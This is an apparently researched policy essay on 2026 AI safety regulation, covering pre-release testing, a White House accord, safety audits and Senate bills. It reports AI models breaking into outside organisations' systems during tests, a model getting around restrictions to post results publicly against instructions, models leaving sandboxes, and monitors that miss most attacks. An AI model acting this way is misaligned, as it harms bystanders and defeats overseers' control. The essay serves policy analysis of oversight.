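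Early behaviour tests can help too. After the break-ins, Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and, like one of the original exercises, had no legitimate solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. At that rate, three independent runs would have revealed the problem more than 99% of the time. But the company designed this test with hindsight and used an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behaviour. Newer models took such actions in 31% and 33% of runs, but only after saying, correctly, that the situation was fake, and this awareness limits what the results show.

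Tests will miss some failures, so a developer should give a new model to a few employees first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Existing tests hadn't revealed a problem, but during limited internal use the model got around restrictions and posted its results on a public website, despite instructions to share them only inside the company. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sessions, and then restored limited access.

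OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, and that developers need to be able to pause or withdraw a model. The case supports that. But OpenAI published this account on July 20, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, so careful staging of one model hadn't protected the company from an incident with another. A rule would have to cover every capable model a developer has, including research models that nobody plans to sell. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has since proposed a related check, a waiting period before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

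The government also needs to be told about failures. In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards and requirements for containment and disclosure. Developers should have to notify victims within a set time after they first have good reason to suspect a breach. They should also have to contact someone responsible, which an email to a public tip line may not achieve. A deadline of days looks practical, because Anthropic notified Irregular and the three affected organisations four days after it began its July review, even though one of them was hard to reach.

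### When the test is the danger

If more testing is required, powerful models will run without their guardrails more often, sometimes on other organisations' computers. Government testers face this problem too. In the July exercise that went wrong with Mythos 5, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given models internet access so that they could find tools as a real attacker would. It recorded 19 actions outside its intended limits. Two were by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI (2026), and the rest were by another developer's models. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, as ComplexDiscovery noted. It detected the activity three days after the exercise began and contained it within about an hour.

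Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* defends some use of the internet in tests, because a test without it may underestimate what an attacker could do. The firm says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. At one break-in per 10,000 runs, the three million trials needed to rule out one-in-a-million failures would produce 300 break-ins. At a tenth of that rate, they would produce 30. Large numbers of runs are therefore safe only in a sealed environment. For the few exercises that need the internet, testers could keep the scale small and have a person watching who can stop them.

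Guardrails can also stay on for tests that don't measure raw ability. OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A test of whether employees can safely use a model for programming should include those protections.

Rushed testing makes accidents more likely. Irregular usually had 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations, and a source told Axios that the firm and the developers hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) observed that relying on one firm also spread a single mistake across the cases at Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. But replacing Irregular wouldn't solve the problem, because it had no part in the Hugging Face attack or in a separate incident during another firm's test of the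 Chinese model Kimi (EDRM, 2026). A federal rule that required more tests without allowing time to prepare them or setting standards for the testers could cause more incidents.

These risks don't justify skipping the tests. Someone would eventually have used the same models on the open internet, and testing showed developers what the models might do there. Anthropic believes the guardrails on its released models would have blocked its three main cases, so ordinary customers were probably safer than the bystanders to its tests.

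### Before publishing the weights

Published weights come without the developer's filters and monitoring, so an official deciding whether weights are safe to publish would learn little from a good test result obtained with ChatGPT's software and instructions in place.

Users can also retrain the model. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of Anthropic's ordinary models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. The experiment didn't involve published weights, but it shows how much further training can change a model that behaved well in the original test. A rule should require the developer to test versions it has tried to make dangerous by training away refusals and adding hacking or biology skills, using a budget that a capable attacker could afford.

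Even then, people will find better ways to use a model after its release. One precaution would be to require a margin, so that a model just below the danger threshold can't be published. Another would be to make the developer offer the model through its own servers for a few months before publishing it. The developer could then learn from real use while it could still withdraw the model.

This delay would hold up outside researchers, who can study weights in ways that a customer interface doesn't allow. Developers abroad might also publish a similar model in the meantime. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. If an equally capable model is already available to download, holding back another achieves little, so the rule should allow its release. Waiting is most justified for the first open model to reach a dangerous level, because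 a few months would give hospitals and utilities time to repair their systems. A mandatory wait would also be most likely to end up in court in that case, since the law on publishing weights remains unsettled.

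## The White House accord of September 2026: internal controls and outside auditors

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a set of voluntary safety commitments at the White House. The signing came eleven days after Google became the fourth developer to confirm that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Trump published the commitments as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document has one page of text and one page of signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

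The accord covers both the training and deployment of models, so it applies early enough to matter for break-ins like those of 2026. Trump's June order deals mainly with the weeks before a release. The accord also names biological and chemical threats, whereas the June order's benchmark measures only hacking. But the accord contains no promise to run any particular test before release or to hold back a model that does badly.

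### The four layers

The accord starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports most of the text, in which each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in "areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
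2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

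Banks organise their risk controls in a similar way. The engineers who run a monitoring system may not notice that it has stopped working, or may not want to report it, so other people check on them.

The board committee may be the most useful layer. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu noted. Executives might have dismissed warnings from a second internal team too, but under the accord the staff running the controls would also report to directors. The directors' influence would depend on their independence, which the accord does not define. At Meta, for instance, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can vote out a director who angers him.

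The companies promised to fix the problems these checks reveal, which goes further than the 2023 pledges. The accord calls for processes that resolve issues promptly, but it sets no deadline and doesn't require a company to pause training or delay a release in the meantime. A company that learned in March that its monitor missed most attacks could release the model in April, replace the monitor in June, and argue that it had resolved the issue promptly.

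The accord also does not define a frontier model. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to decide how broad their own oversight is. This objection fits the first layer especially well, because the company chooses what to monitor, how closely, and what result counts as a problem. Those in the other three layers then check whether the company did what it chose to do.

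### Who signed and who didn't

The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The White House's December statement lists Musk's company as SpaceX. Nvidia is best known for the chips the others use, but it also trains models.

All four companies with confirmed break-ins in 2026 signed the accord. Microsoft and Amazon did not, although both train their own models and had signed the 2023 pledges. No Chinese developer signed the accord. This limits what it can achieve even if every signatory keeps its word, because customers and attackers can move to companies that did not sign.

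### The task force and its deadlines

On October 4, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Scott Kupor, Undersecretary of Defense Emil Michael, and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Chairman Andrew Ferguson. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported Ferguson's role.

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. That gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on three areas of risk, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026): hacking and the protection of critical infrastructure; biological danger and other uses of AI that can help or harm; and how to control models and who answers for them.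 *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) notes that no new laws or rules came up at the meeting. Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run a working group on the accord, and Michael is building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

That week the task force's leaders had warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that they issued the warning because a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. None of the accord's four layers requires companies to notify the government or victims of an incident. The task force was therefore asking for more than the companies had agreed to, and OpenAI's handling of the Medicare breach had shown that the lack of such a duty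 was a problem.

The accord itself had no dates. On December 3 the companies and the task force agreed on some, which Stan lists from the White House statement:

| Date | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
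| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

Somewhat oddly, each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to apply. The early start could help if the auditor spends January learning how the company works. But an auditor who helps write the standards will later judge its own work.

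The companies also set no date for finishing an audit. A company could sign a contract on December 31, receive its first report in 2028, and still meet every deadline in the table. Anthropic released three new models in the ten weeks ending November 9, so even a yearly audit would usually describe controls on models the company had already replaced.

Some of the vagueness is in the December statement itself. The controls are to monitor how models behave in "critical areas", a term that nobody has defined, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). The task force and the companies will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Microsoft hasn't made the commitments, but it may learn a good deal about them through the forum, which it helped to found in 2023.

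### Auditing controls and testing a model

Under the accord, an outside auditor checks whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", in wording quoted by Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. This audit of controls covers whether the company does what it said it would do. It doesn't test what the model does, so a company can pass it with a dangerous model.

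Suppose a company has three rules for its hacking tests. Staff must confirm that the test environment has no internet connection, run a monitor on every transcript, and review each alert within a day. The company ran 900 tests last year. An auditor picks 60 at random and finds that each has a signed checklist and a monitoring log, and that staff reviewed every alert within a day, so the company passes.

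Another team then gives the same model an impossible hacking task in a sealed environment that includes simulated companies it isn't permitted to attack. The model attacks those companies in 40% of runs, and the monitor flags one attack in 50. The auditor made no mistake, since staff followed every rule, but the rules relied on a monitor that missed almost every attack.

The audit is also less conclusive than it sounds. As with clean test runs, finding no failures in a sample of 60 rules out only failure rates above about 5%, so roughly 45 of 900 tests could still have gone unchecked.

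The example resembles Anthropic's experience with the monitor that flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in a replayed break-in. An auditor who checked only that the monitor was running would have found nothing wrong.

In 2012, Meta, then called Facebook, settled with the FTC and agreed to have an outside firm assess its privacy controls every two years. The accounting firm PwC found the controls effective from February 2015 to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that a researcher had passed its users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm.

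Audits of controls are still useful because a test result describes one version of a model under particular conditions, while a good control protects against every version, including research models that nobody plans to release. But read literally, the accord's phrase "operating as intended" covers only whether the controls run as the company designed them. Accountants who audit internal controls check both whether people followed each control and whether it would work if everybody followed it.

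An ambitious auditor could read the text more broadly. The controls include monitoring a model's capabilities, and the surest way to check a company's measurements is to repeat them. The accord doesn't prohibit this, but a company could also hire an auditor that never asks to test the model.

### Who audits, and who pays

The accord sets no qualifications for auditors, and few organisations could do the whole job. METR and similar nonprofits know how to test models but are small. Accounting firms have many people who can check whether staff followed a procedure, but far fewer who could tell whether a monitor would catch a model that misdescribes what it is doing. A testing firm such as Irregular has the technical skills but built several of the exercises that went wrong in 2026, so it would be auditing its own work in those cases.

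Each company hires its own auditor, and presumably pays it. The obvious worry is that an auditor who wants the contract renewed will go easy on the client. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services to it, while approving accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Financial auditors still take their clients' money, but under rules that have no equivalent in the accord:

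| Question | Financial audit of a large US public company | Safety audit under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards? | Outside bodies under federal supervision | Each company, at least at first |
| Who chooses the auditor? | Independent directors | The company |
| Can the auditor sell the client other services? | The law bans many of them | No limit |
| Who inspects the auditor's work? | An oversight board that Congress created | Nobody |
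| How often does an audit take place? | Every year | No set schedule |
| What does the public see? | The auditor's opinion | No promise to publish anything |

The companies could copy some of this without waiting for a law. The simplest change would be to let the board committee choose the auditor and set the fee, so executives would have less opportunity to reward a lenient one. The six companies could also pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors, though the Frontier Model Forum would be a poor choice because it belongs to the industry.

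Access matters at least as much as money. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. An auditor given only transcripts the company had chosen would almost certainly have missed it. To do the job properly, an auditor would need to interview staff without their managers present, test the company's monitors on past failures, and choose its own samples from the full logs, including those of outside testing firms. The accord guarantees none of this access.

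The accord's reporting terms do not match its purpose. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Zuckerberg stressed at the White House that the public needs confidence in the technology, and the accord promises such confidence to customers and the public. But the auditors report to the board committee, so a hospital choosing a model would know that its developer had an auditor without knowing what the auditor had examined or found.

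Publishing the full audit would be a mistake, because a complete account of a company's weak points would help attackers. Financial auditors handle a similar problem by publishing a short opinion and keeping their working papers private. A safety auditor could do the same if it stated in the opinion which models and controls the audit covered and whether any serious weakness remained.

### What "morally binding" is worth

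Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called it nonbinding. These descriptions can both be right, since courts don't enforce moral obligations. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that the text states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

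Self-regulation has some advantages here. Nobody has written a good public standard for controls during training, and the companies whose models broke into other people's systems know more than most officials about what went wrong. They agreed to meet regularly and update their standards as models improve, which they can do faster than Congress can amend a statute. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the framework a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

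The companies also have some reason to police one another, because a disaster at one of them would probably bring harsher rules for all six. American nuclear companies reasoned this way after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident and set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. But they also had a federal regulator that could shut down a reactor, while the AI companies have no regulator with a comparable duty to inspect them. The 2023 pledges also lacked penalties, and researchers found public evidence of compliance on only about half the points they checked.

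All six companies will probably hire an auditor on time, because it costs them little and reporters can easily find out who hasn't. The promise to fix the problems an auditor finds is harder to keep. A moral obligation is weakest when the problem is found shortly before a big release, since a delay would cost a great deal and nobody outside the company would know about the finding.

The administration could still punish a company informally. It had shown in June that it could force a model offline, and the task force's warning in October had a threatening tone. But officials would decide case by case, with no published standard for what counts as a breach. A company on good terms with the White House might expect more lenient treatment than others.

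### Could a broken promise count as deception?

The FTC might be able to enforce part of the accord without a new AI law. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices, and the commission has long used it against companies that broke their own published privacy promises. The commission has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers and affect their choices.

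The case would be easy against a company that falsely announced in January that it had hired an independent auditor. It would be harder against a company that signed the accord and never hired one. According to Faisal, the White House described the December measures as commitments the companies "will aim" to meet, and failing to achieve an aim doesn't prove that the company lied about having it. The promise of "robust internal controls" would be even harder to enforce, because a company can call almost any control robust, and courts often find that no reasonable customer relies on such vague praise.

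Whether the promise is material would depend on the customer. A bank about to let an agent into its payment systems would probably care whether the developer has an auditor, while someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday may not. However, most victims of the 2026 break-ins weren't relying on a developer's promise when its model attacked them, so a law against misleading customers fits their situation badly.

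Penalties are also slow. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive act. It gets an order, then can seek fines if the company violates it. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019 came after the commission concluded that the company had violated a 2012 settlement. An AI company that broke its promise once might only be ordered to hire an outside assessor, which it had already promised to do.

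As a member of the task force, FTC head Ferguson knows exactly what the companies agreed to, but he would have to bring a case over an agreement that his own task force oversees and the President has presented as a success. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws without his approval. Shareholders of a listed company such as Meta or Nvidia can also sue if false statements about safety inflated the share price.

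All of these routes work better against specific claims than against vague ones. If a company's December roadmap names its auditor, lists the controls and gives dates, a later breach will be much easier to prove, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the roadmap short.

### The clause on future laws

The signatories committed themselves to the controls whether or not a law requires them. This is firmer than the 2023 pledges, which the companies intended to last only until regulation replaced them. The signatories also agreed that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps" into laws or regulations, but they set no date and didn't commit to supporting a bill. An AI safety bill failed to advance in the Senate on the day of the signing.

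The people involved already disagree about what comes next. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to Basu. Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules and, Mascellino reports, told the press that AI firms should police themselves.

If Congress copied the four layers into a statute unchanged, companies would still decide what to monitor and what counts as a failure. Officials could punish a company for having no auditor, but they would have a much weaker case against one that released a dangerous model while all its controls were working as intended. A law meant to stop such a release would also have to set a test for the model itself.

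## Bills and proposals to make testing mandatory

Only Congress can give the executive branch clear power to make developers test their models and to block the release of models that fail badly. Senators introduced or drafted three main designs for such a law in 2025 and 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined another in November 2026. None had become law by early December.

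Much of the pressure for mandatory testing came from the summer's break-ins. Twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's party leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, on September 16. The signers ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards instead of leaving them to companies. They also wanted independent evaluators to examine models before internal and external deployment, and a federal law that left states free to go further. They called this the minimum they would expect, but did not say which test result should stop a release.

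### Warner's two bills

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, began with a fairly mild bill, the Secure A.I. Development Act of July 2026. It would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights and technical details at least 21 days before putting the model on the market. A company that didn't would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026).

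That bill would let the NSA test the model but not order the developer to fix it. The agency's director would only "share relevant guidance" with the developer. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, describes the result as a mandatory checkpoint without formal licensing. The July plans that Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) announced would have kept incident reporting voluntary.

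By September the public had learned of most of the year's break-ins, and Warner had a firmer bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. It would create an AI Safety Board at the Commerce Department, require access to a model 45 days before release, and make safety standards enforceable. Developers would have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours, presumably for the more serious ones.

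OpenAI knew of the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before it told the Australian agency. If the deadlines run from when a company learns of an incident, a 29-day delay in telling the government would meet the 30-day deadline but miss the 72-hour one by 26 days.

Warner asked the Senate on September 29 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Cruz chairs the committee that oversees the Commerce Department, where the new board would sit, and he was negotiating a different bill. He had said that effort concerned catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats, and he said he was frustrated that the two parties hadn't agreed on it. Those statements suggest that he objected to Warner's bill,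 or to passing it without a committee vote, more than to any federal law.

Unanimous consent is a poor way to create a regulator because senators mostly use it for uncontroversial measures. Two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and IRS customer service, passed the Senate that week. Warner said on October 1 that he would keep pushing the AI bill.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

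Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a testing bill exactly a year before Warner's attempt. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would assign testing to the Energy Department, which would have 90 days after enactment to set up an evaluation program. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is the same as the one in Biden's order and has the same weaknesses.

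The department is a reasonable choice because it runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, and these have large supercomputers and staff who can handle classified work.

According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, some of the tests would be classified, and all would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". The sponsors want officials to look for threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties. Testers can measure whether a model can break into a power company's network, but damage to the labor market is much harder to test for before release because it depends on how employers use the model.

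Nobody could deploy a covered system commercially without joining the program and giving the department whatever it requested, including code, training data and weights. The fine for not complying would be at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. That is ten times the minimum in Warner's July bill, but less than 4% of daily revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. To make a company of that size comply, the government would therefore have to rely mainly on the ban on deployment, backed by fines well above the minimum.

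The bill bars developers from deploying models if they don't take part in testing, but like Biden's order it doesn't make release depend on the test results. Officials would use what they learned to propose permanent oversight to Congress about a year later. Testing first makes sense if nobody yet knows what standard to set, though the public has to rely on the developer's judgment in the meantime.

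Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, citing the "rogue AI agent swarms" of the summer. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

### The draft from the Senate talks

The bill Cruz was negotiating had better prospects for a time, because he was working with Thune, the majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. On September 10, Semafor reported that senators might introduce it the following week (Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). They never published a text, so the known terms come from Senate aides and others who spoke to Reuters.

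The draft Senate bill would give developers of the most capable models a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. They would have to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their products, and the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of this, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could also block certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. Stan (2026) adds in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would override state AI laws and that senators were still discussing how much power the government would have.

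A duty of care is less likely to go out of date than a list of required tests, because "reasonable steps" can come to include a new precaution as soon as it becomes available. But a developer may not know what is reasonable until a regulator or judge decides.

American courts have not always accepted the argument that whatever a whole industry does must be reasonable. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, though most tugs at the time didn't have them. By the same reasoning, an AI developer whose monitor missed most attacks would not escape liability merely because its competitors' monitors were just as bad.

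The main dispute in the talks was over who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. Semafor's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that disagreements over how far to go had returned within a day of the optimistic report. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by September 29. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January.

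### Amodei's plan

On November 30, Amodei published an outline of a law that would begin earlier in a model's life than the Senate proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risks depend heavily on choices that developers and governments make, and proposes five elements for a federal law:

- A developer assesses the risks each time it begins training a new frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
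- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test frontier models for dangers in biology, hacking and loss of control, among other national security risks.
- Evaluators work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access".
- A company waits, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- The law also moderates how fast AI advances across the industry.

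The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). He also argues that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

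The waiting period, which Amodei calls a speed limit, deals with a danger that a test before release can't address. If each model speeds up research on the next, developers may soon have models far beyond what their guardrails and tests can handle. The wait would give people time to examine each model before it contributes to the next.

Anthropic has begun with a milder version, an experimental 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. The company is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work, on top of dozens who moved earlier, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

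Fourteen days is at most a quarter of the wait Amodei would ask of everyone. He would presumably answer that a company can't wait three months alone when, as he puts it, American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That is fair, and it is also his argument for a law, since one company that refuses to wait can put everybody at risk.

Amodei opposes a pause, calling it infeasible and undesirable. On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed going much further, with a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

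### One model under four rules

Suppose a large American developer trains a model from January through March 2027, using 2 × 10^26 operations. Its staff start using the model on April 1, and the company plans to sell it from July 1. With its guardrails off, the model breaks into a well-defended test network in one attempt out of five. Experts need six hours to get around the guardrails. In a behaviour test, the model leaves its sandbox without permission in 2% of runs.

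| Question | Warner's September bill | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Draft from the Senate talks | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does the government or an outside tester get the model? | By May 17 | Before July 1, with no fixed number of days | No known date | Evaluators are inside the company throughout; risk assessments come in January and by April 1 |
| Who decides on release? | The company, within standards the government can enforce | The company, once it has taken part | The government can block, and a court can review | The government can block at any stage |
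| What evidence counts? | Results compared with the standards | Energy Department tests, some of them classified | Proof of reasonable precautions; senators disagreed over who would test | The company's risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators' findings |
| What if the agency is late? | The 45 days run out, and a breach of the standards would be the main ground for stopping the model | A developer that has cooperated can probably release | Unsettled | The administrative process would have to decide |

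By May 17, the developer's staff would have used the model for 46 days. Warner's bill would therefore give the government a reasonable chance to examine the model before public release, but not before internal use began. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's ban on commercial deployment probably wouldn't apply to internal use. Only Amodei's plan clearly requires a check before April 1. If the waiting period ran from the end of training, the developer also couldn't use the model to help build its successor until sometime between May 30 and June 29.

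None of the proposals settles whether this model should go on sale, or whether one successful break-in out of five is too many if the guardrails hold for six hours. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would leave that judgment to the company. Under Warner's bill, the answer would depend on standards that officials still had to write. Under a duty of care, the company could defend itself by showing that its competitors' guardrails held for less than six hours. Officials would need a number, or at least a method, to apply Amodei's phrase "unacceptable risk" consistently.

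The rule for a missed testing deadline deserves more attention than it usually gets. An equipment failure, for example, could leave testers only half finished on a July 1 deadline. If developers can then release the model without approval, an understaffed agency will let dangerous models through, but if they must wait for approval, the law becomes a licensing system, even if its sponsors call it something else, and the same agency will delay harmless models.

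American merger law offers a workable compromise. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. They can then go ahead unless officials ask for more information, which extends the wait, or persuade a court to stop the deal. An AI law could likewise let the developer release on July 1 unless the agency had extended the wait once, by perhaps 30 days, and given a specific reason in writing. To stop the release after that, officials would have to block it formally and defend their decision.

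### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term refers to an industry shaping regulation for its own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation often begins this way, because established companies want rules that keep competitors out.

The charge is plausible on its face. Anthropic can afford evaluators, auditors and lawyers more easily than a small company can, and a limit on how fast the whole industry advances would tend to keep today's leaders ahead. A Lawfare review of an earlier Amodei essay advised policymakers to take his views seriously but with some scepticism, because he has "significant skin in the game". In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that people had accused Anthropic of this before.

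But a company that wanted only to burden its rivals would be unlikely to ask for the government to have the power to stop the company's own training runs, or to invite outsiders to work in its offices with nearly the same access as employees. The organisations behind the September letter also wanted binding rules, and most of them don't sell AI models. Anthropic's motives are not evidence for or against a 60-day wait.

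A confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers is the better evidence for Sacks's suspicion. Politico obtained it in October. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would also override some state laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

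That is a high bar, and on the public evidence, the "fix this code" trick that led Commerce to shut off Fable in June would not have come close to meeting it. Anthropic had good reason to want protection against another order like that one, and some limit on the government's discretion is necessary. But "imminent" is a strange condition for a test before release. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon may pose no imminent risk while it remains on the developer's servers, and once the risk is imminent, it may be too late to block the release.

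Under this draft, developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. That condition wouldn't stop a developer from hiring a different evaluator next time. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

The objection to Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill came from people who wanted stricter regulation. Safety advocates, some of them "viscerally angry", said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei's outline six weeks later used the broader test of unacceptable risk and left states more freedom. It is still unknown whether Anthropic would support a bill with that wording once lawyers had worked through its consequences.

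Regulatory capture is a real danger, but it is a concern about particular clauses more than about regulation as a whole. To reduce the risk, Congress could have the government assign the testers and rotate the evaluators who work inside companies. Federal examiners already work inside the largest American banks, and critics have long worried that they get too friendly with the people they supervise.

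### Small and open developers

Hawley and Blumenthal's compute trigger would spare most small companies, as Biden's did. The definition in Warner's July bill is less predictable. It describes a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health (U.S. Senate, 2026). A small company might publish a modest open model that somebody else could make good at hacking with a few million dollars of further training. Whether the original model qualified as a frontier model would depend on how much modification the officials writing the tests chose to count.

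One way to limit the burden is to make the duties grow with the developer. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, does this in three tiers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis, sets out the numbers:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold | Disclosure and incident reports |
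| Large | $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Also a safety framework, registration and a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | $5 billion and $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

About five companies would be in the top tier. The base tier has no minimum revenue, so it covers rich laboratories with nothing to sell, which an earlier draft would have exempted from every duty. But these laboratories would still escape the audit if a developer must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds to count as large. Revenue reflects what a company can afford more than what its model can do, so it would be better to require tests based on a model's capabilities and use company size to decide who pays for them.

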